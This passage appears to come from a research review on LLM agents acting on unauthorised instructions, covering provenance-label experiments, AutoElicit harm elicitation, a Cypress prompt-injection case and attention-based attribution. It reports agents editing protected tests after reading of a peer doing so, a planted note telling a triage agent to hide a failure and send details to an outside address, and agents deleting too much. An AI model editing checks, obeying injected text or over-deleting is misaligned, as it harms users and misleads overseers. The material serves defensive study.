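*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a fair test. It kept the task, the added sentence and the sentence's position the same, and changed only a line giving the sentence's source. In one task, the agent should exchange items for a customer, but the added sentence is an instruction to cancel the order instead. The sentence is labeled once as coming from a trusted, current source and once as coming from an untrusted, external one.

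Across 450 such tasks and five open models, changing the label changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the sentence competed with the right action, and in 1.7% when the sentence supported that action. When a competing sentence was labelled as untrusted, the models chose wrongly 9.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the sentence was absent. The untrusted sentence therefore did a little harm on average, and a large part of that harm came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the weakest of the five models.

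Those figures come from prompts that included a short policy on which sources may decide what. Without the policy, the error rate with an untrusted competing sentence was 14.9%. The policy helped Mistral-Small most, reducing its errors from 20.8% to 2.7%, but had no effect on DeepSeek. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern with cancelled promises, where a written rule helped only the more capable models.

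Despite its careful pairing, the experiment doesn't measure how often models rightly comply with instructions, because it counts the original action as correct even when the competing sentence carries the trusted label. A model that follows a trusted correction is therefore scored as wrong. The source label is also only a line of text in the prompt, as in Zhu and colleagues' label experiments.

People don't fully agree on which texts have authority. Three outside annotators relabelled part of the material, sorting each text by whether it could properly support a choice, competed with that choice without authorisation, or did neither. They agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a text was an unauthorised competitor. Their consensus matched the researchers' labels for 78.9% of the texts. Any compliance rate is therefore uncertain too, because it depends on someone's judgement of which messages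 the agent should have obeyed.

Liao and colleagues also tested what happens when the correct evidence is missing, which is when many stale instructions cause errors. In one task, a traveller has just authorised two bags, but an old preference for four remains in the context. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers deleted the current authorisation, it chose four, and when they also deleted the old preference, it chose two again. This pattern, in which the model errs only when the correct evidence is missing and the stray text remains, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons. An ordinary test would have passed the model on the complete prompt and missed its dependence on the current authorisation. In use, a failed lookup could remove that authorisation without anyone noticing.

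All five models are fairly small, and the researchers deliberately mixed authorised and unauthorised text into the tasks. They warn that their rates do not measure how often such errors happen in deployed systems.

### Messages from other agents

Few tests involve a second agent. Zhang's *The Troy Moment* does, using the same impossible repairs as its test of forged permission. In some runs, the agent reads that another agent edited the protected test and finished its task. It also reads either that nobody penalised the other agent or that somebody reverted the change.

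None of the three models edited the test in any of the 104 runs with such a message. In 74 of these, the system prompt told the agent never to treat another agent's behaviour as permission, so the agent didn't have to work this out itself. The prompt in the other 30 runs left that sentence out but still prohibited changes to the tests. The result is encouraging after the July incident, but one sentence about one peer puts much less pressure on an agent than a busy message board does. Also, no combination of model, prompt and message had more than seven runs.

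The agent's tools also affected the outcome. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the forged permission and could change files only by writing a formal patch, it seriously considered editing the test in 1 of 7 runs but never made the edit. With a shell and a text editor, it considered the edit in 5 of 7 runs and made it in 2. A wrongful compliance rate therefore applies only to a model in a particular harness, and an owner who gives the agent different tools should measure it again.

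In 42 runs, Zhang also had teams of three agents work on the tasks with a shared message board. This was the most natural of the tests because the agents wrote the messages themselves as they worked. Typically, one agent posted a finding and the others checked the relevant code before accepting it or changing course. Teams that combined all three models noticed in 19 of 21 runs that no correct repair could pass the protected test, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol.

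The claims were easy to check because they were about code that every agent could open. But an agent that reads the instruction "delete all records older than 30 days" can't find out by inspecting the records whether anyone wanted them deleted.

### Harm without an attacker, and stray text from a failed test

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, with no attacker involved. They describe earlier evidence of accidental harm, including evidence from developers' model cards, as anecdotal. In their leading example, a user asks for a new account with restricted access, and the agent turns on password logins for the entire machine, which makes the machine easier to break into.

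AutoElicit searches for realistic requests that lead an agent to cause harm without asking for it. Starting from an ordinary task, a language model proposes a plausible harm and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. The agent carries out the new request, and another model checks what it did. If nothing went wrong, AutoElicit rewords the request again, up to ten times. Separate judges reject wordings that ask for the harm outright or that no real user would write.

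AutoElicit started from 361 reworded requests and elicited harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku with up to 72.5% of those for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those for tasks involving several applications. The original wording of these tasks had caused no harm in five runs. Human reviewers who checked a sample confirmed 79.5% of the harms the automatic judge had reported.

These percentages measure how often a determined search succeeds, and most of the successes needed at least one further rewording, so a user who writes a request once runs a much lower risk. In a later, more informative experiment, Jones and colleagues took 117 requests that people had confirmed led at least one Claude model to do harm, and gave them unchanged to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the requests led to a harmful action in at least one of three attempts. The wordings therefore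 exposed weaknesses that many agents share. One recurrent weakness was deleting too much in response to a vague request to clean up.

The study has no attacker, and the agent is misled by its own user's request. The agent is right to follow that request but takes it too far, so the study doesn't quite cover unintended instructions. The most similar case in this reference is the coding agent that might read a question about slow tests as permission to fix them.

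*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes the opposite combination, in which an attacker's text reaches the agent by an accidental route. Cypress is a program that tests websites automatically. Mikhalev, an infrastructure engineer, set up a small shop page that was supposed to shorten customers' delivery notes to 40 characters. One test fails because it finds a 407-character note, and the error message quotes the note in full. When an agent summarises the night's failures for the team, it reads the note as part of its prompt.

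The note starts as a delivery instruction and goes on to requests for the agent, such as leaving this failure out of the summary and sending the details to an outside address. Between 8 and 29 November 2026, one of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 attempts, and the other two did so in 12 and 9. The surrounding software stopped these actions every time, because the agent held no credentials and could post only through a separate program.

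The note reached the agent without a break-in, because error messages quote what went wrong so that engineers can see it. An innocent note would get through the same way. A customer might write "please ignore the last one, my mistake", and the agent might drop the last failure from its summary. Mikhalev's setup could test for this kind of accident by changing one sentence. The 156 attempts show how one model handles a note addressed directly to it, and the result is probably an upper limit for an innocent note.

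The two models that seldom acted on the note copied it into nearly every summary they wrote. Counting completed actions would not detect this copying, but any agent that read the summaries would receive the same instruction from another agent instead of a customer.

### Finding the text behind an action

In a test, researchers know which sentence they planted, but someone investigating an accident has to work out which passage in a long context led to the unwanted tool call. The model's written reasoning is one source of evidence, and Kariyappa and Suh used it to sort failures, but it doesn't always show how the model reached its answer.

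Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Guides the Agent?*, look inside the model instead. For each token that a language model writes, it computes weights over the earlier tokens, called attention, which control how much it takes from each. A model has many layers, and each layer computes several sets of weights. The researchers' system, AttnLocate, works as follows:

1. When the model writes a tool call, AttnLocate averages the sets of weights within each layer.
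2. It combines the layers, giving the most influence to those about two thirds of the way through the model.
3. For each token of outside material, it summarises how strongly the tool call drew on that token.
4. A small neural network, trained on known cases, reads these summaries along the text and marks the start and end of the passage that guided the call, or reports that there is none.
5. AttnLocate looks up who supplied the passage and compares that source's authority with what the action requires.

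If $\bar{A}^{(l)}$ is the averaged attention in layer $l$ of $L$, the combination in the second step is

$$A = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\,\bar{A}^{(l)}, \qquad w_l \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mu \approx \frac{2L}{3},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly a layer's influence falls off with its distance from $\mu$.

In the example of the slow tests, AttnLocate should mark "Delete the recordings folder" and name the subagent as its source.

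The researchers tested the method on attacks that had succeeded against small open models. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the marked passage $\hat{\tau}$ and the true one $\tau$,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat{\tau} \cap \tau|}{|\hat{\tau} \cup \tau|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.743, so the method usually found the right sentence or most of it. It detected 93.4% of the hijacked calls and raised a false alarm on 6.7% of the others.

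Those rates are good enough for investigating a call already known to be wrong, but less suitable for continuous monitoring. If text without authority guided 100 of 10,000 calls, AttnLocate would catch about 93 of them and raise about 660 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

Long contexts make detection harder. The method caught 97% of hijacked calls when the context had at most 256 tokens and 86% when it had more than 2,048. Working agents often read far more than 2,048 tokens.

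Attention is also an imperfect sign of influence, because some tokens receive a lot of it whatever the model is doing. Before Gao and colleagues corrected for this, the false alarm rate was about 42%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial models.

Another problem, particularly for accidents, is that AttnLocate takes a passage's source from the labels in the context, so it repeats any mistake in them. It could mark the right sentence in the email that the email agent invented and still wrongly name the tool as the source.

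*PRISM* (2026) also reads a model's internal activations and lists the instructions the model appears to be under. If "delete all records older than 30 days" appeared on agent B's list, an investigator would know that the model had taken the line as an order, but would have to find out separately where the order came from.

Rerunning the model without a suspect passage gives more direct evidence, but deleting one passage at a time can mislead. In the baggage task, deleting the old preference from the complete prompt changes nothing, because the current authorisation is still there, and an investigator might conclude that the old preference is harmless. To catch such cases, Liao and colleagues tried the passages in combination. If $v(S)$ is the model's support for an action when it sees only the passages in $S$, then

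$$I(a,b) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

measures what two passages do together beyond their separate effects. With eight passages, the researchers could score all 256 combinations. Sixteen passages would need 65,536, so for longer contexts they first selected the passages most likely to matter. With sixteen, this selection kept 88% of the unauthorised competing ones. A full day's work by an agent may contain thousands.

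### What the tests leave out

Like OpenAI's IH-Challenge, ManyIH-Bench can't show whether an agent will obey an unintended instruction that no other instruction contradicts. IH-Benchmark includes such unopposed instructions, but the agent shouldn't follow any of them, so the test can't distinguish good judgment from a habit of ignoring tool output. None of the tests in this section compares a real order with the same order sent as a drill, the distinction that mattered in the queue accident.

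Most of the tests also end with the first agent that reads the text, but in a larger system the next agent may see only a summary. Suppose a message starts with the label "test" and passes through five agents, each of which drops the label 5% of the time. The label then arrives in only 77% of cases ($0.95^5$). In the rest, the last agent may obey an order that it would have ignored with the label attached. A test of that agent alone, with the label always present, would miss this failure. Agents can also act before they have read a message, as the group orders in *Worse Together* showed, and a test that places the message directly in the context can't reproduce this.

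None of these rates measures how often accidents happen in use. If agents read $N$ messages, a share $p$ of which lack authority, and have a wrongful compliance rate $W$, the expected number of wrongful actions is $N \times p \times W$. The tests estimate $W$ for messages that researchers wrote or selected because they were difficult, but they don't estimate $p$. The comparison of the two candidates used an invented value of 1% for $p$, and the choice between them depends heavily on it. If only one message in 10,000 lacked authority, a wrongful action would have to be about 14,000 times as bad as a missed order for B to be the better choice. To estimate $p$, an owner would have to sample real messages and ask the senders which ones they had meant as orders.
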